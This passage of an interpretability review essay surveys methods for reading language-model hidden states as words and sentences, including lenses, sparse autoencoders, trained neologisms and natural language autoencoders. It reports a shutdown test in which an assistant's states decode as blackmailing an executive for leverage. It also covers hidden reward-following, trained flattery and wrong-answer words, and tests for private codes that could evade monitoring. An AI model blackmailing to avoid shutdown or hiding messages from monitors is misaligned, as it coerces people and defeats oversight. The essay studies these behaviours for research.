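Treating those lists as the models' real vocabularies would be misleading. Feucht and colleagues point out that there is no reference list to check them against, so a high score may reflect a flaw in the method. They also tested only two Llama models. The erasure effect is better supported, and it suggests that a readout in official tokens uses the wrong units at positions where the model has combined tokens into a larger unit. But most of these larger units are ordinary words, names and phrases, which a readout with a longer vocabulary could include.

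### Making the list longer

Gurnee and colleagues try to extend the J-lens to whole phrases in an appendix. This is difficult because the J-lens depends on how a small change in the state affects the score of one output token. The probability of a whole phrase also depends on which tokens the model samples first, so there is no single score to differentiate.

Their template lens avoids the problem by working from examples. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude writes short passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. The researchers average the model's states at the end of these passages, which gives μ_w for the word w, and compute

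t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

μ is the average over all the words, Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how states vary and which numbers vary together, and λI is a small term that keeps the inverse stable. Subtracting μ removes what all the passages share. Multiplying by the inverse gives less weight to directions in which states vary a lot anyway. The resulting direction separates contexts where the model is about to output w from contexts where it isn't, however many tokens w has.

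On 126 questions whose hidden middle step was one to four tokens long, the J-lens did well on single tokens and much worse as the names got longer, while the template lens performed about the same at every length. Swaps followed the same pattern. When the researchers asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and replaced the "Tchaikovsky" template with the "Beethoven" one, the answer changed from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the J-lens vectors of the names' first fragments, "tch" and "beeth", couldn't produce this change.

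The template lens has drawbacks, however. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips ahead to the answer. A few words turn up in its readouts regardless of the text, and the researchers filter them out. Someone also has to choose the words in advance, which is impractical for long phrases. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection on Hugging Face, includes a template lens for Qwen3.6-27B, so outsiders can examine these problems.

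To cover phrases that nobody has listed, Gurnee and colleagues trained two more models. The first turns any phrase into an approximate template vector. The second, the "oracle", proposes phrases for a given state and is rewarded in training when a positive weighted sum of their vectors rebuilds that state well. The researchers tried the oracle lens on a test in which an AI assistant learns that the executive about to shut it down is having an affair. Where the J-lens had shown "black", the oracle lens gave "blackmail him by revealing" and "personal leverage over him".

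On Claude Haiku 4.5, the oracle's phrases explained 31% of the variance on average. This figure isn't comparable with the 10% figure, because the researchers measured it on "whitened" states, which are rescaled so that a few widely varying directions can't dominate, and they didn't subtract the variance explained by chance. The result still suggests that short English phrases can express some of what the token list omits.

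### Comparing states with words in context

A vocabulary item also has only one vector at a given layer, so "stories" has the same vector whether it means tales or the floors of a building. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed list with a large collection of words in context. The method runs about three million image captions through a language model and stores the hidden states at the words, keeping up to 20 different contexts per vocabulary item. To read a new state, it finds the stored states that point in the most similar direction and returns their words and captions. The match for one image of a building was "stories" in "building with many stories".

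They tested this on vision-language models, which convert patches of an image into vectors and feed them to a language model as if they were tokens. These patches are a hard case for a word readout because no word in the input corresponds to them. GPT-5 looked at each patch and judged whether any of the top five words was related to it. On average across 15 models and all the layers tested, it found a related word for 68% of patches with LatentLens, 24% with the logit lens, and 32% with a method that compares states with the input embeddings.

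GPT-5 saw only the matched words, not the captions around them, so LatentLens's advantage didn't come from longer descriptions. LatentLens could join word fragments into whole words, as with "belfry", but much of the gain probably comes from comparing states with middle-layer states instead of vectors from the model's input or output. The logit lens's bias towards output shows clearly in pictures of text. On a patch showing the word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens returned "potato", the likely next word.

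This is good evidence that a state can have nameable content even when its readout makes no sense. But the standard was generous. A word counted if it matched something elsewhere in the image, and the stored words came from image captions, which were likely to suit pictures. On two of the larger models, with 32 and 34 billion parameters, LatentLens found a related word for only about a third of patches. In its lay summary, *LatentLens* concludes that language models represent most image patches much as they represent words. But every state has a nearest neighbour, and Krojer and colleagues haven't studied whether the matches affect what the model does. They also haven't tested the method on the states of ordinary text, where the J-lens results come from.

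### A list has no grammar

Adding tokens to the list doesn't show how they fit together. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" involve the same three concepts, and a readout that gives "dog", "bit" and "man" similar weights for both sentences loses the difference between them. Summing the tokens' vectors doesn't recover it, because v_dog + v_bit + v_man is the same in any order. A model that distinguishes the sentences must record who did what in some other way.

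Gurnee and colleagues think it plausible that Claude imposes such structure by assigning roles to concepts or combining them into relations, but they don't report testing this directly. Part of the structure may be spread over several positions, so a reader might recover some of it by comparing the readouts at "dog" and "man". Gurnee and colleagues also cite Bogdan and Lindsey, who found that models store facts about a person in different formats depending on whether the text is discussing that person now or did so earlier. A token that names such a fact wouldn't by itself show whether the fact is about the current person or an earlier one.

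The oracle lens does better here because its phrases have word order, which a ranked list of single tokens lacks. In "blackmail him by revealing", that order relates an act to a victim and a method.

### Directions that barely affect the scores

The logit lens could also miss content because the unembedding matrix hardly responds to it. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of taking a matrix apart, makes this precise. It finds perpendicular directions r_1, r_2, … in the space of hidden states, each with a strength σ_i, such that

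squared length of W_U·h = σ_1²(r_1·h)² + σ_2²(r_2·h)² + …

If σ_i is small, the model can store a large value along r_i and the scores will hardly change. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, calls the 5% of directions with the smallest strengths the "dark" subspace. In Llama 2 13B, this subspace has 256 of the 5,120 directions. Cancedda initially hypothesized that a model might keep long-range information about a text there, where it wouldn't interfere with the next-word prediction.

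Removing the dark directions from the early layers made Llama 2's predictions much worse. Given a prompt about watching grizzly bears in Alaska, the filtered model produced strings like "the GS, the E, the S". But these directions mainly helped to direct attention, rather than to hold information about the text. An attention head has to distribute a fixed total amount of attention, so when nothing in the text is relevant to it, it puts most of that attention on the special marker that begins every text, which researchers call an attention sink. In Llama 2 13B, the feed-forward network in layer 3 writes a very large, almost entirely dark vector at that marker, and the heads use this vector to recognise the sink.

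To check this, Cancedda exchanged the dark parts of states between unrelated texts. The opening marker has the same state in every text, so the exchange left the sink intact and changed the dark parts of the other states. The sharp loss of accuracy associated with the dark directions disappeared, but it returned when Cancedda filtered only the marker. When Cancedda kept the dark directions and removed the next-weakest 25% of directions after layer 12, the average prediction loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74.

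Cancedda therefore found mostly signals that the model uses for its own operation in the directions the logit lens registers most weakly. The result also shows that a vector can be very large and carry no information about the text, which is a reason to be cautious about any argument from variance. However, the result covers only one family of models and the weakest directions of the unembedding matrix. The J-lens multiplies that matrix by an averaged Jacobian, so it may register different directions weakly.

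### Dictionaries that don't start from the vocabulary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives an independent check, because it learns its directions from the hidden states themselves. Its first half turns a state h into a long list of feature strengths f, and its second half rebuilds the state from them:

f = ReLU(W_enc·h + b_enc)

h ≈ f_1·d_1 + f_2·d_2 + … + b

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training pushes the SAE to rebuild the state accurately while keeping most of the strengths at zero. Each direction d_i is a feature.

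Gurnee and colleagues trained SAEs on Claude and checked how many of the SAEs' features were word-like. The SAE they describe in most detail has a million features. They passed each feature's direction through the J-lens and measured the excess kurtosis of the resulting token scores, which is near zero when the scores form a bell curve and high when a few tokens score far above the rest. After they excluded "motor" features, which mainly cause the model to output a particular token next, at most about 15% of the features in any layer passed their threshold.

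A typical word-like feature responded to numerical limits, in phrases such as "strictly positive", and its top tokens were "limits", "Limit", "lím" and similar forms. The least word-like features mostly tracked syntax and bookkeeping. One responded to the loop variable in a for-loop that counts down, and another to section headers in academic papers. Their top tokens had no visible connection to what they responded to. Counting features doesn't measure information either, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that an SAE may mix word-like and other content in one feature. Still, these results agree with the variance figures. Most of what the researchers could identify outside the J-space was the low-level record-keeping that a model needs to process text.

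The feed-forward networks in the early workspace layers respond even more strongly to the most word-like SAE features than to J-lens vectors. The feature for limits also suggests why, since it covers several spellings and more than one language, while a J-lens vector represents a single token.

Researchers still use words to interpret SAE features. They usually read the texts that activate a feature most, or have a language model describe those texts, to produce an English label. These labels can be very clear even when the token readout is useless. For example, one of the low-kurtosis features responds to "the first digit of a page range in an academic citation", which no single vocabulary item expresses. For features like this one, the loss comes from using single tokens rather than from using language.

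An SAE reconstructs the hidden state incompletely. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that the error falls as the dictionary grows but levels off above zero. One explanation the paper discusses is that some of the state has a denser structure than a sum of a few features can capture. A single linear map from the hidden state predicts a large part of the error, and the sizes of a small SAE's errors on individual tokens predict those of a much larger one. SAEs of different sizes therefore tend to reconstruct the same tokens poorly. Since no feature covers what they leave out, researchers have no label for it.

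## The view that some machine concepts need new words

Template lenses and phrase-writing models offer more possible translations, but only ones made of things people already say. Hewitt and colleagues think researchers will need new words (neologisms) to discuss some machine concepts with each other and with the model.

### Two sets of concepts

The argument uses a diagram that Kim drew in 2022, with one circle for the concepts humans have (H) and another for those machines have (M). Interpretability researchers mostly study the overlap, by picking a human concept such as truth and searching the model for it. Hewitt and colleagues are more interested in the part of M outside H. Their example is from 2016, when the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in the second game against the champion Lee Sedol, and went on to win. They suggest that AlphaGo may have recognised a general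 pattern that humans had not thought of, though nobody has worked out what that pattern would be.

One move is weak evidence for a concept, since a program that searches many continuations can find a good move without any general idea behind it. But the paper assumes that human and machine concepts differ, rather than trying to prove it, and adds that even apparent matches would probably differ on close inspection. In 2017, for example, OpenAI found a single neuron that tracked the sentiment of a text fairly well. The name "sentiment neuron" suggests that it responds to what people mean by sentiment. A new label, such as "sentiment_M", would remind researchers that the two probably differ in some cases. A word readout can mislead in the same way, because even when it prints the right token, the reader may wrongly assume that the model's concept is the human one.

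A new word also has to be general enough to be worth learning but specific enough to be informative. People have no word for the exact position of the chairs around one table because they would hardly ever use it. "Thing" applies to so much that it conveys very little. "Doomscroll" and "vibe" fall in between. Hewitt and colleagues want terms for machine concepts at about that level, less detailed than an account of the network's arithmetic but more informative than a test score. The terms should also combine with other words. English speakers can make "houseboat" and "courthouse" from "house", which would be awkward if they had to define a house each time.

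If human and machine concepts are converging anyway, new words would be only a temporary fix. The natural abstraction hypothesis gives one reason to expect convergence, and the steady improvement of language models might seem like another. Hewitt and colleagues reply that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can still drastically change a model's response, for reasons nobody understands. They also expect the gap to widen with systems that surpass people, because those systems can do things people don't yet know how to do.

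They concede more to the objection that existing language is enough because a concept without a word can still be described. They accept that any concept may be describable, and reply only that the description could be long and cumbersome. This makes their thesis more modest than the paper's title. Using a paragraph where a word would be handier is inconvenient, but it doesn't prevent understanding.

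### How to train a new word

The paper proposes a method for giving a model a new word, w. Researchers first add w to the vocabulary, with its own row E_w in the embedding matrix. The row starts out random or as a copy of some unrelated word's row. They then collect training examples. Each has a prompt x that contains the word, such as "How do I get promoted? Give me a w answer", along with a chosen response y_c that shows the intended concept and a rejected response y_r that doesn't. Finally, they freeze the rest of the model and adjust only the new row:

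minimise over E_w: average of L(x, y_c, y_r)

L is a loss, a number that falls as the model favours the chosen responses more. The simplest version is −log p(y_c | x), which is small when the model gives the chosen response a high probability. The researchers got better results from a loss that also compares the chosen response with the rejected one.

Training finds a vector for w that makes the chosen responses more likely, without anyone specifying what w means. People can then use w in a prompt like any other word. If they leave it out, the model behaves exactly as it did before, because nothing else in it has changed.

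*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested the method in more depth. In this version, the model can take the new word as input but can't output it, because the word has no row in the unembedding matrix. A word readout therefore can't show the new word either.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) gives its new token a row in the output matrix too, so a readout could in principle include it. The method's purpose, however, is to tie an unwanted trait to a prompt that users can hardly reach. Researchers teach the token to stand for the trait, then use it as the whole system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) while they train the model on data that shows the trait. They remove the token before release.

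### What the trained words did

Hewitt and colleagues first tried the method on Gemma. They used one new word in place of "ensure" in requests for answers of a certain length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. Gemma never met the length limits on the test questions when the requests used "ensure", but it met them much more often with the new word.

The researchers trained another new word for requesting variety. They had the larger model Gemini 1.5 Pro write several successive answers to each question, and preferred each new answer to the one before. They then asked Gemma to guess a whole number from 1 to 9. Without the new word, it favoured 5 and 7 so heavily that even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the correct number, whereas ten random guesses would have a 69% chance. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied and substantially raised its chance of success.

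A third new word, good_M, was meant to convey a machine concept to people. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them, and the researchers used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected response. Asked for an "extremely good_M" tiramisu recipe, Gemma wrote an effusive one. Asked for an "extremely not good_M" recipe, it refused, although it had seen no examples with "not" in training. Over 50 samples of each request, Gemma rated its own answers 3.8 out of 5 on average for "extremely good_M" and 3.2 for "extremely not good_M". Gemma strongly tends to give a 4 anyway, so the word seems better at producing answers it rates poorly than answers it rates unusually highly. People can learn from this that Gemma rates refusals low and may favour rich language, but ordinary English can express that too.

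For the larger study, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues chose seven simple concepts, including flattery, brevity and wrong answers. They trained a word for each on 2,100 examples and tested it on 100 new questions, using Gemma 3 4B. They measured success as the share of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training data that the word closed:

(score with the new word − usual score) / (training-data score − usual score)

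For example, Gemma's usual answers scored 1.6 out of 10 for flattery, and the training answers scored 8.5. On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between the usual answers and the training answers. They did worst on long answers, closing 36%.

This is good evidence that one trained vector can steer a model, but it doesn't show that the vector names a previously unnamed concept. The researchers made the training answers by giving a strong model instructions such as "Be as concise as possible", so all seven concepts already had short English descriptions. So did five more concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, such as "references to islands and geographical locations". For four of these five, responses scored about as well when the prompt used the new word as when it used the English description. They scored somewhat worse for the fifth, which was about payments.

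It also doesn't show that Gemma already had each concept as a single unit. Since nothing else in the model changes, the new word can only draw on abilities Gemma already had, but Gemma can be able to do something without having a concept of it. Training optimizes a vector to produce the chosen answers, whether or not Gemma represents what they have in common. To settle this, researchers would need to find the concept in Gemma's hidden states on ordinary prompts and then check that the new word activates the same representation.

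The trained words also behaved less like ordinary words outside the sentence used to train them. On five of the concepts, they closed 101% of the gap in that sentence, but an average of 75% across several phrasings and 52% when a prompt combined two of the words. Training on sixteen phrasings, some of them negative, raised the average across phrasings to 96% and the result for combined words to 76%. The new vectors could also grow unusually long, so the researchers penalized length in some versions.

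One of the trained words, "likely", is a better candidate for a machine concept. Adding it to a prompt is meant to produce answers that Gemini would score as more probable than a given reference answer. The researchers collected examples by sampling from Gemini many times and comparing probabilities, so they had no English instruction describing what the answers had in common. They trained "likely" together with words for short answers and answers with more numbers. Gemma gave a "likely" answer 67% of the time with the trained word, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead.

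Some of this success probably came from brevity, since 63% of the answers to a request for "likely" also counted as short. When the researchers asked for an answer that was both numerical and likely, hardly any answers were short, and only 24% were likely. But when they asked only for numbers, the answers weren't noticeably longer, and only 10% were likely. The word therefore seems to do more than shorten answers, though its additional effect is much smaller than the 67% suggests.

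### Asking a model what its new word means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues also prompted Gemma to define the words it had learned. Its training data contained questions and answers but no definitions. Gemma still wrote that answers of the wrong-answer type show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". The researchers call this self-verbalisation.

A model can easily make up a plausible definition, so the researchers tested the definitions with what they call plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in the prompt with the model's own definition and measured whether the model behaved the same way. For the longer definitions, Gemma answered twelve questions about each word. Gemini 2.5 Flash then read these answers, along with Gemma's answers to nearly the same questions without the new word, and condensed them into one instruction. The researchers also asked Gemma for one-word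 synonyms and tested those separately.

| Concept | New word | Written definition | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

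The percentages again show how much of the gap each one closed. On average, a paragraph of existing English did almost as well as the trained word, while the best single synonym did less than half as well. This supports the view that one existing word is often not enough, but it counts against the claim that existing vocabulary can't express what the new words mean.

However, the test only checks whether the definition produces the same score. The wrong-answer definition calls for things like random strings of characters, misspellings and truncated replies, whereas the original training instruction called for "a factually wrong, fatally flawed, or otherwise incorrect answer". A judge who rates wrongness will give gibberish a high score too, which may be how the definition reached 127%. Gemini may also sometimes describe behaviour it can see in Gemma's replies instead of what Gemma says about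 itself. The paper suggests this may have happened with "like", a word Gemma may have used a lot while answering the questions.

Some of the synonyms may also come from the words the researchers used as starting points. They started the short-answer vector from "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for that vector included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. They started the vector for frequent use of "like" from "single", and got "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". These look more like synonyms for the starting words than for the trained concepts. "Accurate" wasn't an entirely neutral starting word either, since asking for an "accurate" answer closed 27% of the gap for short answers.

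The strangest synonym, "lack", came from the single-sentence word. It appeared when Gemma was prompted for ten synonyms, and the output also included a false explanation that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". Even so, adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not been exposed to the trained word, the same phrase cut the median reply from 37 sentences to 4 and reduced one tiramisu recipe to a list of ingredients and the word "Repeat".

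Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that affects models in a way people wouldn't expect from its meaning. This is a reason for caution when reading a model's states through its vocabulary, because a token can have a meaning for the model that isn't in any dictionary. But everybody already has the concept behind "lack", which is a short answer.

Researchers can also create a word from a definition. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trains new embeddings on written definitions alone, again with the rest of the model frozen. The concepts include hallucination, a fictional "Austral Tower", and recasting, in which a language teacher repeats a learner's faulty sentence in corrected form. A word made this way abbreviates text that already exists. A capable model may not even need training. When Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues put ten examples of a new word's use in the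 prompt, Gemma closed only 46% of the gap on average, but Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 96%. Inventing the word itself is easy, since a model will readily build new jargon from Greek or Latin roots if asked, as *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) notes.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The best evidence that people can acquire a concept from a machine comes from a chess system, not a language model. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any person. It has no vocabulary to translate its states into. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in its hidden states and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

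AlphaZero chooses a move by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For each position, the researchers took the line of play it preferred and one or more lines it considered worse. Let z⁺_t be the network's internal state t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻_t its state at the same point in a worse line. They then looked for a vector v that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t for every t up to T

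The inequality requires the preferred line to contain at least as much of the concept as the worse one at every step. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and keeping it small leaves most entries at zero. A vector of zeros would satisfy the formula as written, so a working version needs some positive margin. The researchers reversed the inequality to find things AlphaZero avoids. To focus on advanced ideas, they used positions where two versions of AlphaZero with slightly different strengths disagreed about the best move.

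Many of the resulting vectors could represent familiar ideas, or apply to only one position. To find teachable ones, the researchers used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student, choosing one that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions where the concept applied. This requirement removed 97.6% of the candidates. They trained the student on some of the positions where the concept applied and tested it on others. It improved much more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so the examples evidently taught something more specific than how to play good chess.

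They then tested for novelty by comparing positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from grandmasters' games. In the layer where they looked hardest, AlphaZero's positions produced states that spanned 8,269 dimensions, against 7,857 for the human ones. For each concept vector, they computed

novelty = error when rebuilding v from k directions in human games − error when rebuilding it from k directions in AlphaZero's games

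They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1% and left about 17 of every 1,000 candidates. A positive score shows that AlphaZero's games represent the concept better than human games do, but a human may still have had the idea.

Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, without names or explanations, before trying new puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

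| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The reported average gain is 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, since this pattern of whole-puzzle gains and losses should give at least 0.3. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. They acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty, and that the first round may have led the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have helped separate that effect from learning the particular concepts.

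The concepts were hard to put into words. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop only to provoke a pawn move that weakens Black's king, then retreats the bishop and later gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop. Strong players know each of these ideas, but the combination was new enough that a grandmaster called a related plan "not natural". The researchers admit that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for one concept have in common. They argue that any description in ordinary language will make a new concept sound like the old ones, and that a novel concept may need its own term. They avoided the problem by teaching the concepts through examples.

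AlphaZero also shares many concepts with human players. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from its internal states, although it had never seen a human game. This is better support for the idea that machines and people converge on the same concepts than similar results in language models, because AlphaZero, unlike a language model, couldn't have copied the concepts from people.

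### No word, no short description, or beyond people

A concept can lack a single word and still be easy to explain. "Prompt injection" has no token of its own, and English has no exact word for the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a feeling of warmth and coziness in company. Most of the trained neologisms stand for concepts that already have ordinary English words, such as "flattery" and "refusal", and good_M involves preferences that people can state in a sentence. New words for such concepts offer convenience and control. A readout of single tokens may still miss these concepts or break them up, but a short phrase would be enough to repair the loss.

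The problem is more serious if a concept has no short description. The AlphaZero concepts are the strongest candidates, since their discoverers could describe them only roughly and weren't sure the descriptions were accurate. "Likely" may be another. Its definition is short but refers to a calculation by Gemini, so knowing it doesn't help a person recognise a likely answer. A new word would be most useful for such concepts, but people would still have to learn its meaning through examples or a longer explanation. How much ordinary sentences can convey is a question about free-text methods.

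It is much harder to test whether any machine concept is beyond human understanding. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) defines a machine concept as any property whose value is some function of the machine, which covers everything from "the machine refuses to answer" to "neuron 1383 fires". It proposes testing whether people grasp such a concept by asking them to predict its value on new examples. The grandmasters faced a similar test and did better after seeing AlphaZero's solutions. They made no progress on five concepts, but four puzzles per concept are too few to show whether a concept is impossible to learn or just difficult.

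Prompts in which one meaningless word changes the response are another possible case, though a model can be oversensitive to a word without having a concept behind it. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues also mention work by Cloud and others, who found that text with no apparent meaning to humans can pass behavioural traits from one model to another of the same family. People can't read the message in such text, but they may still have a word for the trait. The chess study doesn't show how common unlearnable concepts are, because it kept only concepts that another version of AlphaZero could learn from examples.

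## The view that sentences can say what single tokens cannot

Gemma's written definitions of its new words worked much better than single synonyms did. Some researchers likewise attribute the faults of word readouts to using single tokens, not to using language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the logit lens and sparse autoencoders both express a hidden state as a weighted sum of items from a fixed list. Free text is not limited in this way and has grammar, but a model has to write it and may make things up.

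### Asking a model to describe a vector

Two methods from 2024, Patchscopes and SelfIE, need no training. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes how they work. A researcher copies a hidden state out of the model under study, called the target, and inserts it into a second copy of the model while that copy reads a prompt such as "The name of the city is". The second copy then completes the prompt. This can work because both copies use the same internal format. Researchers testing Patchscopes usually insert the state at each layer in turn and count a success if any of the answers is right, so each test allows as many attempts as the model has layers.

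An activation oracle is a model that researchers have trained to answer questions about hidden states. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, write a prompt with placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, they add a hidden state v from the target to the oracle's own state h:

h_new = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The rescaling gives the added vector the same length as h, so states from different layers are added at a comparable size. The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about the target's instructions, others are yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest require the oracle to give the words just before or after the ones whose states it receives.

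This approach only works where researchers already know the answers to the training questions. A question's wording can also bias the oracle's answer. When Fraser-Taliente's team trained their own oracles, simple rewording changed scores by up to 10 percentage points. When given a state from a conversation about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up an explanation about memorable brand names. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists hallucination and vagueness among known problems and proposes giving oracles states from several layers and positions at once.

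### How a natural language autoencoder works

Nobody knows the true content of an arbitrary hidden state, so a model can't be given correct descriptions to learn from. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids this problem by turning the hidden state, a vector, into text and then turning the text back into a vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in May 2026, and Slava Chalnev had independently developed a similar one.

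An NLA consists of two models that start as copies of the target. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector. The hidden state h, multiplied by a constant, replaces the usual embedding of one special token in that prompt. The verbaliser then writes a description z of four or five short passages. The reconstructor has only the target's layers up to the one that produced h. It reads z, and a learned matrix and constant turn its state at the last token into R(z), an estimate of h.

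Training minimises the squared distance between the guess and the original:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where h̄ is the average hidden state:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Suppose guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.5, and the NLA's error is 0.15. The NLA's FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. The researchers first scale every hidden state to length 1, so the score doesn't reflect anything a state's length might encode.

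These formulas don't require the description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text turned into gibberish while the FVE kept rising. One of the two precautions the researchers now take is a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text that break off at a random point and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. The verbaliser learns to produce these guesses from the corresponding hidden states, and the reconstructor learns to predict the hidden states from the guesses. Claude has no access to the hidden states, so at this stage the descriptions are summaries of the text. They already give an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

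The next stage is reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each state, the reconstructor produces a state from each description, and training makes the descriptions that gave closer reconstructions more likely. The reconstructor keeps learning at the same time. As another precaution, training penalises the verbaliser more the further its token probabilities drift from what they were after the warm start, which keeps the text close to ordinary English. The finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, each at a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

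Twenty-five J-lens vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond chance, so sentences seem to do far better. But the methods also differ in other ways. The J-lens reconstruction adds up fixed vectors, while the NLA's reconstructor is a large part of a language model and can learn what usually goes with a given topic. The NLA's descriptions can also run to hundreds of tokens. It would be fairer to train a reconstructor on bare lists of words and see how much worse it does.

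### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

Because the reconstructor converts text into vectors, researchers can edit a description and insert the resulting vector into the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude Opus 4.6 continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The NLA's description at the line break, before the model had written the second line, mentioned a rabbit.

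The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference:

Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

They then added this difference to the hidden state at the line break and nowhere else:

h_new = h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the edit. At 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the state. At that strength and above, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, though, and some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole state with the one rebuilt from the edited description didn't change Opus's rhyme. The same replacement did work on Haiku 3.5, at the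 layer where earlier research had located the plan. The researchers suggest that Opus may store its plan mainly at another layer or spread it over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be too inaccurate.

This experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn English into vectors that affect the model. It is weaker evidence that the original description was right, because adding a strong enough "mouse" vector might change the rhyme even if the original state contained no plan.

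A second experiment partly answers this worry. The system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the description of one token in the system prompt so that it penalised even numbers, and steered with the difference. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than it did after steering with a random vector. The edit changed only the description of the reward, so the model had to work out the consequence for its answer. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the state affects the choice but doubt that this makes it a belief about rewards, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call it. A representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards one kind of output, would respond to the edit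 in the same way. The effect is also fragile, since small changes to the prompt alter how often Opus gives an even number, and the experiment doesn't seem to work through Anthropic's public interface.

Both edits replaced individual words, so neither tests whether the descriptions use grammar to express something that a list can't. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, come closer with pairs of similar texts that have different answers to the same question. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" are one such pair. A separate model reads an NLA description, without the text, and answers "Who lent the book?" The score is

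log [ p(right answer | description of this text) / p(right answer | description of the other text) ]

A description that mentions only a loan scores zero. On three open models, the average score was roughly 0.6 to 1.1 after the warm start and rose to between 1.2 and 2.4 within a few hundred training steps. A score of 1.2 means the matching description makes the right answer about three times as probable as the other description does, and a score of 2.4 means about eleven times. The descriptions therefore contain more than the general subject of a text. But the pairs also cover differences such as topic and tense, so the average doesn't show how well the descriptions record who did what.

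### Tests for a hidden code

The verbaliser and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code. For example, the choice between two synonyms might carry information to the reconstructor that no human reader would notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages and translating them into French, to change the wording but keep the meaning. FVE fell only slightly each time, and the drop didn't grow during training. FVE fell a lot when they cut descriptions to two or three sentences or removed contradictions, but those changes also remove content.

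Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found much the same with a released NLA based on Qwen2.5-7B. Paraphrasing a description did only 2.1% as much damage as replacing it with one from a different conversation. Neither study found a private code, though the paraphrasing model in this one was also a version of Qwen2.5-7B and might have preserved a habit of wording that the two share.

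### What the descriptions get wrong

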